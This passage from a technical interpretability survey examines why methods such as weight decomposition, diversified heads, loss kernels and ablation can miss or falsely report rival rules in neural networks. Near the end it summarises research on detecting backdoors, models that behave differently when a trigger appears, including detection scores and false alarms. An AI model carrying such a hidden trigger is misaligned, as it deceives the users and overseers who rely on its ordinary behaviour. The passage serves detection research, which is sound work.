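| Each rule spread over 20 subcomponents | 0.034 | At most 0.029 | Drop A |
| Contributions doubled to 4 and 6 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 | Drop A |

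In all four cases, dropping B would add more to the loss than keeping it. In the last three, VPD would therefore mark B as needed and A as never needed, even though both rules contribute to every answer.

The third case may be the most realistic, since a shape detector in a real network would probably involve many subcomponents across several layers. In the last case, doubling the contributions saturates the output. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995 with A and 0.998 without it. Rule A adds twice as much to the score as before, but removing it makes less difference because the output is so close to certainty.

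The weights of rule A would still exist, probably in subcomponents whose importance is always 0, since VPD heavily penalises a large remainder. About 29,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents in the language model had almost no importance, and an analyst would have little reason to inspect them. In the targeted method, rule A could end up in Δ, which nobody tries to interpret.

The missing rule can decide the answer on other inputs. In the network with doubled contributions, suppose a picture has a clear shape but a faint conflicting texture, with a = 4 and b = −2. The full network's score is +2, so it classifies the picture by shape. With only rule B, the score is −2 and the answer changes. The importance network was never trained on a picture that needed A, so it may not mark A as important here either.

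A stronger adversary would not solve this, because it can remove only what the importance network leaves unprotected. If B has an importance of 1, the adversary can switch off A but never both rules. Training therefore does not produce the divergence of 0.65 that would show that the rules can replace each other.

### Parts that cancel

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does discuss the opposite case, in which two parts cancel each other. Suppose the score is 5, and one part adds 10 to it while another subtracts 10. Removing both leaves the score at 5, but removing only the first lowers it to −5. A method that tested only joint removal could classify both parts as unimportant. VPD has to mark both as important, because it requires the output to stay the same under every combination of removals.

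When rules are redundant, VPD can nearly satisfy its requirement by protecting any one of them. If the rules were equally strong, two training runs might protect different ones. The strict test that exposes cancelling parts therefore does not force VPD to find redundant rules.

### Rules that always act together

Even when VPD keeps both rules, it may not separate them. In the two-rule network, the final layer adds a and b, so its weight matrix is the single row (1, 1). One subcomponent can represent the whole row, with a penalty of 0.0017. Using a separate subcomponent for each rule would double the penalty. The frequency term does not favour splitting the rules, because both are important on the same inputs.

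Earlier layers offer a better chance, as they do for dictionary learning. But the clustering step could still put the two rules back together. According to the researchers' approximation, merging two equally frequent subcomponents lowers the description length if

α < [q/(1 − q)] × ½ log₂ k,

where q is the probability that one is important given that the other is. If both rules are important on every input, q is 1 and the limit is infinite, so the step would merge them whatever the value of α. Training may therefore drop a rule that it does not need, and clustering may combine two that it does.

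Two experiments show parts merging in this way. In one, Chrisman and colleagues tested their local loss landscape decomposition, which splits gradients instead of the weights themselves, on a toy network with 30 inputs. They arranged the data so that the inputs in each group of five were always active or inactive together, and the method found one part for each group. They intended this result, but it would be wrong if the members of a group were rival rules.

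Their method also does not specify how to remove a part, because it finds directions in weight space rather than parts that add up to the network's weights. In a toy network that squared its inputs, moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, but moving them far enough began to affect other outputs. It is uncertain how well gradients measured at the trained weights predict the effect of larger changes.

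In their other experiment, also on the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a targeted decomposition of the two Python lines. They found 77 subcomponents, while the same lines activated 1,708 in the full decomposition. They explain that subcomponents which always act together on the target text, at constant strengths, can merge into one. Training data on which two rules always agree could have a similar effect.

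### An experiment on redundant mechanisms

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested redundancy directly. They trained a toy transformer to copy a number from one position to another. During training, they randomly switched off either of its two attention layers, but never both at once, so each layer learned to copy the number on its own. When the researchers decomposed this model, they missed many of the attention subcomponents, which ended up in Δ.

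They detected the loss by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a model that contained only the active subcomponents. If the removal does much more damage in the second model, something outside the active subcomponents must have been compensating in the first. In the two-rule network with doubled contributions, removing B raises the divergence by 0.02 in the full network, but by 0.69 when A has already been removed.

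The same test found tentative signs that mechanisms were missing from the CSS decomposition, but no such signs for the decomposition of the Python lines. The test works only when the compensation is almost complete, so it covers a small fraction of subcomponents. It can show that something is missing but does not identify the missing rule.

The two attention layers do the same job, so they are copies rather than rivals. But VPD's loss depends only on the data it trains on, where copies and rivals can look the same, so the experiment is still reasonable evidence that targeted decomposition can miss a rival rule. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that nobody has yet addressed the problem for full decompositions.

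The local target used by Cao and colleagues might help. If one matrix writes a and b to separate neurons, leaving out rule A gives a squared error of 4, or 16 when the contributions are doubled. A saturated output would then no longer hide the missing rule. They did not test this, and the sparse dictionary in their method could still merge the rules.

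## What can take the place of labelled examples

Labelled probes can distinguish rules that agree on every training example, but only if the researcher has already guessed a rule. Researchers have tried several substitutes that require less guesswork. All of them still depend on some knowledge of the rules, though where they use it is not always obvious.

### Inputs on which the rules disagree

The most direct substitute is a set of unlabelled inputs on which the cues sometimes conflict. Researchers don't have to name the cues or supply the right answers. Targeted weight decomposition similarly requires them to choose inputs but not to guess the rule. The DivDis method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses such unlabelled inputs.

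DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads, on top of shared earlier layers. Every head learns to classify the labelled training examples correctly, while the loss pushes the heads towards unrelated answers on the unlabelled inputs:

loss = Σᵢ L_class(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_mix(fᵢ),

where the middle sum runs over pairs of heads. L_class is the ordinary classification loss of head fᵢ on the training data. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs, which is zero when one head's answers reveal nothing about the other's. L_mix keeps each head's overall proportions of answers close to a chosen mix, so that no head can give every unlabelled input the same answer.

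Lee and colleagues used mutual information rather than a simple reward for disagreement, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answers while relying on the same cue. The two-rule example shows another advantage. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of shape and texture equally often. Both heads in each pair below classify every training picture correctly.

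| Pair of heads | Unlabelled pictures on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and shape | 0% | 0.69 |
| Shape and texture | 50% | 0 |
| Positive if either cue is positive, and positive only if both are | 50% | 0.08 |

A loss that counted disagreements would rate the last two pairs equally, whereas mutual information favours shape and texture.

After training, the developer selects a head by labelling a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. They tested the method on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. Two independently trained models reached 34.8%, and selecting the better of them with extra labels raised this only to 36.0%,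 so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. DivDis was less successful on celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method that used group labels to tune its settings.

The results also depend on which unlabelled inputs the developer collects. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method that rewards disagreement directly. Both methods' performance varied greatly with how often the cues agreed in the unlabelled data, and neither loss was best in every case. If every unlabelled picture in the two-rule example had conflicting cues, the shape and texture heads would always give opposite answers. Their mutual information would be 0.69, the same as for two copies of one rule, so DivDis would penalise the pair the analyst wants.

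*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train models to disagree without using a separate set of unlabelled inputs. This is useful when the training data contain some informative examples, but in the two-rule example they contain none.

The main limitation of DivDis is that it finds rules that fit the data, which may not be the rules a given network has. The network with both rules and the two single-rule networks in the first section all fit the same training data. DivDis could therefore produce a shape head and a texture head from those data whichever network the analyst was studying. Attaching the heads to that network's own early layers would not solve this, because a successful texture head would show only that those layers contain information about texture.

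DivDis can still supply guesses. An analyst could collect the pictures on which its heads disagree, run them through the network under study, and use the heads' answers in place of human labels.

### Knowledge of the task

An analyst who knows what form a rule takes inside a network may be able to extract it without any extra inputs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested this on modular addition with wrong labels. Their networks had two layers and computed

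f(a, b) = Wφ(Ueₐ + Ve_b) + μ,

where eₐ and e_b encode two whole numbers from 0 to 112, U, V and W are weight matrices, μ is a constant offset and φ is usually the ReLU function. Each hidden neuron therefore has three lists of 113 weights, one for the possible values of a, one for those of b and one for the possible answers c.

Liu and Lu trained the networks on half of all pairs of numbers and replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random wrong answers. Sufficiently large networks learned all the labels, including the wrong ones. When many of the labels were wrong, the networks did badly on new pairs. Liu and Lu suspected that the networks had still learned addition but that the memorised labels were masking it.

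Networks trained on clean data offered a clue, because their neurons' lists of weights look like waves. Liu and Lu therefore filtered each neuron in the noisy networks:

1. They used a Fourier transform to split the neuron's list of output weights into waves, and found the strongest frequency.
2. They kept only that frequency in all three of the neuron's lists.
3. They ran the filtered neurons together as a network, and the discarded frequencies as another.

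With 80% of the training labels wrong, the filtered network had near-perfect accuracy on new pairs. The discarded frequencies mainly reproduced the wrong labels.

Earlier work on networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU explains why one frequency per neuron can be enough. In the exact solution for those networks, a neuron's three lists are

cos(wa + φ₁), cos(wb + φ₂) and cos(wc + φ₃), with φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

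Squaring the sum of the first two and multiplying by the last gives several terms, including

½ cos(w(a + b − c)),

which, like the Clock algorithm's score, peaks at the correct sum. The other terms can cancel across neurons. The filtered ReLU neurons approximately satisfied the same relation between phases, which is good evidence that the filter had recovered a rule already in the weights.

The filter also worked on a transformer trained with wrong labels, though less completely. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final layer reduced its accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised its accuracy on new pairs from 76.8% to 87.8%.

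Liu and Lu then tried to separate addition from memorisation without using Fourier structure. They gave each neuron a strength score,

strength = max|w| × φ(max|u| + max|v|),

where u, v and w are its three lists of weights. The score measures the largest contribution the neuron could make to an answer. Keeping only the strongest neurons improved accuracy on new pairs, but by much less than the frequency filter did. Applying the filter to those selected neurons did not match its effect on the whole network either. Addition was apparently spread across many neurons that also carried memorised labels, as rules A and B were in the example with mixed neurons.

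The score can be computed without knowledge of the task, but the selection procedure requires it. To decide how many strong neurons to keep, Liu and Lu tried every cut-off and chose the one with the highest accuracy on a correctly labelled validation set. To find the memorising neurons, they started from the weakest and added more until the group reproduced enough of the wrong labels, so they had to know which labels were wrong.

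The frequency filter used neither kind of label, but it relied on knowledge of how networks represent modular addition. Someone who knows that has already guessed one of the rules. This is similar to the semi-supervised experiment with digits and patterns, in which the researchers knew one rule and looked for the other. The filter identifies the known rule and leaves the rest unexplained.

The networks trained on noisy labels are also an easier case than networks with rival rules. With 80% wrong labels, addition gives the training answer for only a fifth of the examples, so the training data are enough to tell it apart from memorisation. Liu and Lu's networks trained on clean labels come closer to the harder case, because addition and a memorised list of answers agree on every training pair. Filtering generally improved accuracy on new pairs in these networks too, but this does not show that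 the discarded part could have produced the training answers on its own.

The two filtered networks also do not add up to the original. Suppose the kept frequency contributes 2 to a neuron's input and the discarded frequencies contribute −3. The neuron's ReLU outputs 2 in one filtered network and 0 in the other, for a sum of 2. In the original network its total input is −1, so it outputs 0.

### Examples that depend on the same weights

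Some methods look for mechanisms by grouping the training examples that rely on them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) compares the gradients of the loss on individual tokens. If a model uses the same weights to predict two tokens, changing those weights should affect both predictions, and the two gradients should point in similar directions.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted confidently and correctly, computed a gradient for each, and used spectral clustering to sort the tokens into 400 groups by the angles between their gradients. Many groups were coherent, including one for continuing a numerical sequence, but most involved predicting the same token each time.

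The procedure assumes that one skill accounts for each prediction, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of only once. They interpret this as a sign that most predictions involve several skills.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, measure how examples respond to many small changes in the weights, instead of using one gradient per example. They sample weights w near the trained weights w* from a distribution proportional to

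exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2).

The first factor favours weights with a low training loss, and the second keeps the samples close to the trained network. For two examples x and x′, the loss kernel is

K(x, x′) = Cov[loss on x, loss on x′],

the covariance of their losses across the samples. A high value means that the same changes to the weights tend to help or harm both examples.

Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a transformer trained to do both addition and division modulo 97, with separate input symbols for each task. The examples formed a cluster for each task, plus a small one for divisions of zero, and covariances between the tasks were close to zero. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the kernel separated animals from objects and grouped finer categories such as dogs and birds. It also matched individual images by texture, shape or colour. Computing the kernel for 10,000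 images took three hours on four high-end graphics processors.

The clean separation of addition and division has a theoretical explanation. Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance between two tasks is zero if the loss on each task's examples depends only on that task's own weights. They caution that real networks may not divide their weights so neatly. Rival rules violate the assumption even if their weights are separate, because the loss on each training example depends on both sets.

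In the two-rule example, any change to the rules' strengths affects every training picture equally, so any two pictures' losses have a correlation of 1. Gradient clustering would put all the pictures in one group for the same reason. If the balance between the cues varied from picture to picture, the pictures might form one group with strong texture and another with strong shape, but both rules would still act in each group.

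The loss on a shape-only picture depends on α, and the loss on a texture-only picture depends on β. The kernel favours weights that keep the training loss low, so samples with a higher α tend to have a lower β. The two losses would then be negatively correlated, and the correlation would approach −1 as the constraint on the training loss tightened. This negative correlation might distinguish rival rules from unrelated tasks, whose losses have a correlation near zero, but measuring it requires single-cue pictures, which are labelled probes.

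Gordon and colleagues group tokens by susceptibility instead, and their clusters reflect a token's role as well as its identity. An asterisk used for multiplication falls into a different cluster from one used to format text, while "will", "must" and "should" share a cluster. They found 510 clusters, about half of which matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model. In larger models, they found only 241–358 clusters.

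In Gordon and colleagues' theory, a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to several patterns in the data. Their clustering assigns each token to at most one group, even when several patterns explain its susceptibility. They suggest that dictionary learning on the susceptibilities could recover more structure. This might separate patterns that occur in different combinations, but, like dictionary learning on activations, it has difficulty separating two patterns that always occur together.

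Wang and Murfet also used susceptibilities in the bracket experiment. They found that a properly nested sequence followed by two surplus closing brackets raised the complexity of nesting solutions much more than that of counting solutions. But they measured this difference across 30 separate models, which they had already sorted by accuracy on the omitted sequences, and that sorting used labelled probes.

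The same is true of the largest application so far. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) studied a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores chatbot answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Such models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers estimated how each training pair affected the model's losses on three parts of a benchmark. The correct answer had the more elaborate style in the easy part, the two answers had matching styles in the normal part, and the wrong answer had the more elaborate style in the hard part.

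They then calculated new weights for the training pairs that should make the model worse on the easy part and better on the hard part, and retrained it. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part, while the overall score barely changed. The weights on individual pairs also helped trace a side effect, a drop in performance on safety questions, to a small class of training pairs.

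This is a practical way to weaken an unwanted rule, but the easy and hard parts exist because someone had already guessed that style was a problem. The same weights also worked on models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. This transfer is useful for developers, but it suggests that the weights describe the training data at least as much as the mechanisms of any one network.

### Earlier checkpoints

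Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. If one rule formed before another, an early checkpoint might contain only the first, and the change in the weights after that checkpoint might isolate the second.

Rules sometimes form at different times, as the linear and hierarchical rules did in the grammar models. Liu and Lu's networks quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, but their accuracy on new sums improved much later. Adam and colleagues found that InceptionV1 learned to distinguish animals from objects early in training, then dogs from other animals, and finer categories last.

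An analyst cannot assume that a network always learns the simplest rule first. When Liu and Lu trained a network on handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, it had learned 10.75% of the wrong labels after one pass through the data, but only 2.89% of the right ones. After the second pass, it had learned 5.71% of the wrong labels and 48.09% of the right ones. The network learned wrong labels faster at first when every update used the whole training set, and Liu and Lu expect this effect to weaken or disappear with small batches.

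Suppose an early checkpoint of the two-rule network has α = 0 and β = 1, and the final network has α = β = 1. Subtracting the early weights leaves (1, 0), which is the shape rule. But if β was 1.4 at the early checkpoint, subtraction leaves (1, −0.4), which is the shape rule plus a weakening of the texture rule. The method isolates the later rule only if the earlier one has stopped changing. It also would not give a self-contained rule in a case like BERT, where the better rule grew out of the shortcut.

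Choosing the checkpoints is also difficult. When the network adds the shape rule to a texture rule with β = 1, training accuracy is already 100%, and the loss falls only from 0.049 to 0.007. Losses on individual examples might show the change more clearly than the average loss. Michaud and colleagues found repeated improvements across model sizes, so it may be worth looking for similar steps during training, although they warn that noise can look like a sudden transition.

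Developers can also change when a mechanism forms. Wang and Murfet did this in a small language model with the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. They selected training tokens using one component of the matrix of susceptibilities. Giving those tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit's attention heads from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made the heads form earlier. Calculating the component required no labels, but earlier research had identified the circuit it corresponded to. Each change also required training a new network, whose mechanisms might differ from those of the original.

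### Searching for changes in behaviour

An analyst can also search for whatever changes a network's behaviour most and try to interpret it afterwards. Lee and colleagues search over inputs, ranking unlabelled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions. They tried this on images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. During training, the digit and the vehicle always indicated the same class. One label on a highly ranked image was enough to select the better head. A person looking at such an image could see that the digit and the vehicle indicated different classes.

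Disagreement can also mean that an input is unusual. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) gives several heads different biases and uses their disagreement to flag outliers that belong to none of the known classes. An input ranked highly for disagreement may therefore be an outlier rather than evidence that two rules conflict.

The search can instead run over changes to the weights, as the sphere search did on modular addition. A more general version would look for a change δ that maximises

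average difference between f_{θ+δ}(x) and f_θ(x) over unlabelled inputs x,

while keeping the training loss within a small margin of its original value. In the two-rule example, raising α to 1.75 and lowering β to 0.5 leaves the training score at 5. On a picture with a = 2 and b = −3, the score rises from −1 to 2, and the probability of the positive class rises from 0.27 to 0.88. The search would find this change, and the pictures it affects, without any mention of shape or texture.

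But the search would also raise false alarms. Suppose the network that uses only the shape rule (α = 2.5, β = 0) still contains an unused texture detector. Moving its weights to α = β = 1 keeps the training loss the same and changes the conflict score from 5 to −1, so the search would flag this network too, although texture has no effect on its answers.

Distance is a partial clue, because the shape-only network needs a change five times as large as the network with both rules does to bring the conflict score to zero. But no natural cut-off separates the two cases, so the analyst would still need ablation to find out which rules the network uses. In a larger network, many of the nearly flat directions might change the output on unusual inputs without corresponding to any complete rule.

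Liu and Lu found that even a crude change to a trained network can separate generalisation from memorisation. After training, they replaced the ReLU function, max(x, 0), with either x² or max(−x, 0). Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong training labels fell. Since max(x, 0) = ½|x| + ½x and max(−x, 0) = ½|x| − ½x, the second replacement keeps the symmetric part of ReLU and reverses the sign of the rest. This fits Liu and Lu's view that the addition rule is symmetric and that much of the memorisation is not.

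The change did not target particular neurons or labels, but Liu and Lu chose it because they knew the exact solution for networks that square their inputs. They needed both the correct sums and the list of wrong labels to recognise its effect.

| Substitute | What it assumes | What it can separate | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled inputs | The cues come apart in a suitable share of the inputs | Rules that the training data allow | It does not show which rules a given network uses |
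| Knowledge of the task | The analyst knows what form one rule takes in the network | That rule from everything else | The rule is unfamiliar, or the remainder needs explaining |
| Grouping of training examples | Each example depends mainly on one mechanism | Mechanisms that serve different examples | Both rules act on every example |
| Earlier checkpoints | The rules form at different times, and the earlier one then stays stable | A later rule from an earlier one | The rules form together, or one builds on the other |
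| Search for changes in behaviour | Realistic inputs and a useful measure of change are available | Rules whose balance can shift without raising the training loss | Unused detectors and strange inputs also produce large changes |

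## How to check a claimed decomposition

An analyst may report two modules in a network that has only one rule (a false alarm) or overlook a second rule (a miss). If second rules are rare, a large share of even a fairly accurate method's reports can be false alarms. Suppose 10 networks in 100 contain a second rule. If a method flags nine of them and also a tenth of the other 90, nine of its 18 reports are false alarms.

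### Different circuits, one computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues show how easily a false alarm can arise. They gave five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, based on Pythia's training data, or from a mixture of all four.

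To find a circuit, the researchers replaced the signal on each of the model's connections, one at a time, with its value from a corrupted prompt. They discarded the connection if the model's predictions barely changed. They ran this procedure three times for each model and condition, producing 75 circuits.

These circuits appeared to specialise. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, a statistically reliable difference. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. An analyst could have concluded that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

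Further tests contradicted this. Connections that appeared for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. Connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those shared by all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, the output followed the copied activations as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band.

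Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three runs on the same band, yet the circuits were about equally accurate on each other's test data. If a model has several usable routes to an answer, a search that discards connections one by one has to keep one of them, and small differences in the data can determine which.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide this. In many studies, they keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. For the core shared by all five conditions, adding these extra connections to the selected ones raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

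A test that finds no difference is informative only if it can detect a difference when there is one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of each prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule copies a word from the prompt, and the other looks up the answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not table lookup, and disabling the other processing blocks damaged table lookup but not copying.

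The same tests detected the difference in all six models. Two circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Researchers should run every candidate module on every condition before claiming that two modules differ. This is easier in the control because its two rules are specialists. Each prompt calls for only one of them, and the first token shows which conditions to compare. Rival rules are harder to tell apart. In the two-rule example, the shape and texture rules both classify every training picture correctly, so a comparison that used only training pictures would avoid splitting one mechanism into two, but would also mistake these two rules for one mechanism.

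The conditions must therefore include inputs on which the candidate modules could disagree. Once analysts have two candidates, they can rank unlabelled inputs by how much the two disagree, as DivDis does with its heads.

### Interventions that mislead

An intervention can have a clear effect and still mislead researchers about what a part does. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in small language models and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group. Méloux and colleagues had similarly listed every circuit in a toy network.

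The first model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting its 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by which it favoured the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Zeroing the same group reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

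When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The neurons were almost equally active on every question. The answer depended on that constant signal, but the signal showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. The earlier results alone would usually count as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

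Replacing activations with values from other inputs is therefore a useful control, but it can also mislead. In the two-rule network, setting either rule to zero leaves every training answer correct. Replacing b with its value from a picture of the opposite class changes the score from 5 to −1, so the answer becomes wrong. Replacing a in the same way leaves a score of 1, so the answer stays right. An analyst who used only replacement might conclude that rule B is essential and rule A is unimportant. Replacement makes a rule support the wrong class, whereas setting it to zero only removes its contribution.

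Yavuz also tested questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character and copied them into the longer one. The model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. This never happened with random neurons.

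Flipping the answer rarely required all 12 changes. In Qwen, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone for 3 of the 10 questions whose answer flipped. The same was true for 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

Simple addition could explain these separate subsets without parallel mechanisms. If each neuron pushes the answer in the same direction, and the whole group pushes more than twice as hard as necessary, two parts of it may each be enough. The effects did roughly add up, although subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. Separate subsets were also more common when the model's answer had a low margin, so that a smaller push was enough. They existed for 13 of 15 low-margin questions but only 4 of 13 higher-margin ones, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Redundant parts would differ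 in that removing either one would leave the answer unchanged.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that the result of removing one attention head, whether positive or null, is not enough evidence by itself. Researchers also need comparable heads as controls, test data they did not use to select the head, and a measure that has room to change. Accuracy fails this last requirement in the two-rule network because it stays at 100% when either rule is removed.

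### Self-repair

Removing parts one at a time can also miss parts that matter, because later layers of a language model often make up for some of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer could make another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so training with parts missing cannot be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect self-repair across model sizes and families.

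*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The model has to predict "Mary" after reading that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone. Three attention heads help it choose the right name. Removing all three reduces the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

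Gong and colleagues also prove that tests on the intact model can miss a backup. In their example, two components have the same activations, the same local influence on the output and no effect when removed alone. One is irrelevant and the other takes over when the main component fails, but no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them.

A network can compensate for a removed part without switching on a spare one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found two kinds of compensation in GPT-2 small. Some heads normally suppress the predicted name, and do so less once the main heads are removed. Two of these heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads contribute little at first and start to support the answer after the removal.

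Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally comes from counterweights, parts that were already opposing the main signal. Instead of only deleting that signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). In four language models that judged statements true or false, the contribution of a later component r closely followed a straight line:

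E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the part of its contribution that does not depend on the main signal, and γ_r is the slope. A negative slope means that r supports the answer more as the main signal weakens. Of 81 directions they examined, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so other components may behave differently.

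A counterweight opposes the usual answer while the model is intact, so it is not a rival rule. Gradually reducing a candidate's contribution can help distinguish the two. In the two-rule example, rule B contributes 3 whatever happens to rule A. When A is removed, the answer stays the same because B was already enough, not because another part of the network compensates.

Some methods for finding backups would therefore miss rival rules. Gong and colleagues rank each component by how much more its removal changes the model's scores once a known part is gone. On GPT-2 small, their method ranked a backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But removing rule B lowers the score by 3 whether or not rule A is present, so B's ranking would not rise. The interaction between the rules appears only in the network's probabilities,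 which change far more when both rules are removed than the separate removals would suggest.

### Testing parts together

To find redundant parts, an analyst has to remove them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and about 9 quadrillion groups of 11, the number of main and backup heads in the example about Mary and John. A decomposition with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

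Testing every pair would still miss many redundant rules. If three rules each fit the training data, removing any two leaves a third that still fits it. Pair tests can also miss redundancy when each rule consists of many small parts. If rules A and B each have 20 equal parts, removing one part of each lowers the training score only from 5 to 4.75, so the two parts look unimportant even though A and B are redundant.

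Searching in rounds is more practical. The analyst finds a set of parts that can perform the task alone, removes the whole set, and checks whether the rest of the network still performs the task. If it does, the analyst searches the remainder for another set and repeats the process until the network can no longer perform the task. The number of searches depends on the number of rules rather than the number of possible combinations.

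This approach can also fail, because the first search might select half of rule A and half of rule B. The other halves would still give the right training answers but would look like a spare copy of the first set. The analyst would correctly conclude that the network has redundant parts, but would miss that it has rival rules.

### Benchmarks with planted mechanisms

Researchers can measure an unsupervised method's error rates only on networks whose mechanisms they already know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the field lacks widely accepted benchmarks and suggests synthetic tasks with known circuits as one remedy.

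One partial benchmark, *InterpBench* (2024), provides 86 transformers with circuits that researchers planted during training. It compares methods that search for the circuit behind a given task. The method that discards connections one at a time, which Makou and colleagues later used, did much better than methods that train on-off switches. But these methods need someone to specify the task, and the benchmark did not test sparse autoencoders.

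In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in artificial activations and measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a method detects every occurrence of a feature with no false detections. The best sparse autoencoders reached about 0.88, and classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.974. The autoencoders had room for only a quarter of the features, so some mixing of features was likely. The type of autoencoder that reconstructed the activations best was poor at recovering the features, and stronger correlations between features slightly reduced F1 while improving reconstruction.

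Results on planted features also vary greatly with the type of autoencoder. In a test where all 3,200 planted features were equally common, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered three. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active units across a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

The scores also need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six measures from a widely used benchmark. The measure closest to the problem of rival rules tests whether deleting features can remove a misleading cue from a classifier, as in the experiment with professors and nurses. When up to 500 features were deleted, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. On artificial data with known features, the measure could rank worse autoencoders above better ones. Chanin recommends against using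 it.

A backdoor is another kind of planted rule, which makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests methods that flag suspicious inputs. With a simple trigger that the model had learned well, every method scored above 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on activations did worse on complex triggers. A flagged input can be evidence of a second rule, but it does not show where that rule is in the network.

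*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In one test, its method flagged every model with a backdoor, but also two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. The original estimate of the false-alarm rate had used only clean models from one training recipe.

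None of these benchmarks tests whether an unsupervised method can find two planted rules that agree on all the training data. Backdoors are the nearest case, but the training data include the trigger, so a backdoor and the ordinary rule handle different inputs.

### A test protocol

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a network's mechanisms should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A test for rival rules could apply those standards as follows:

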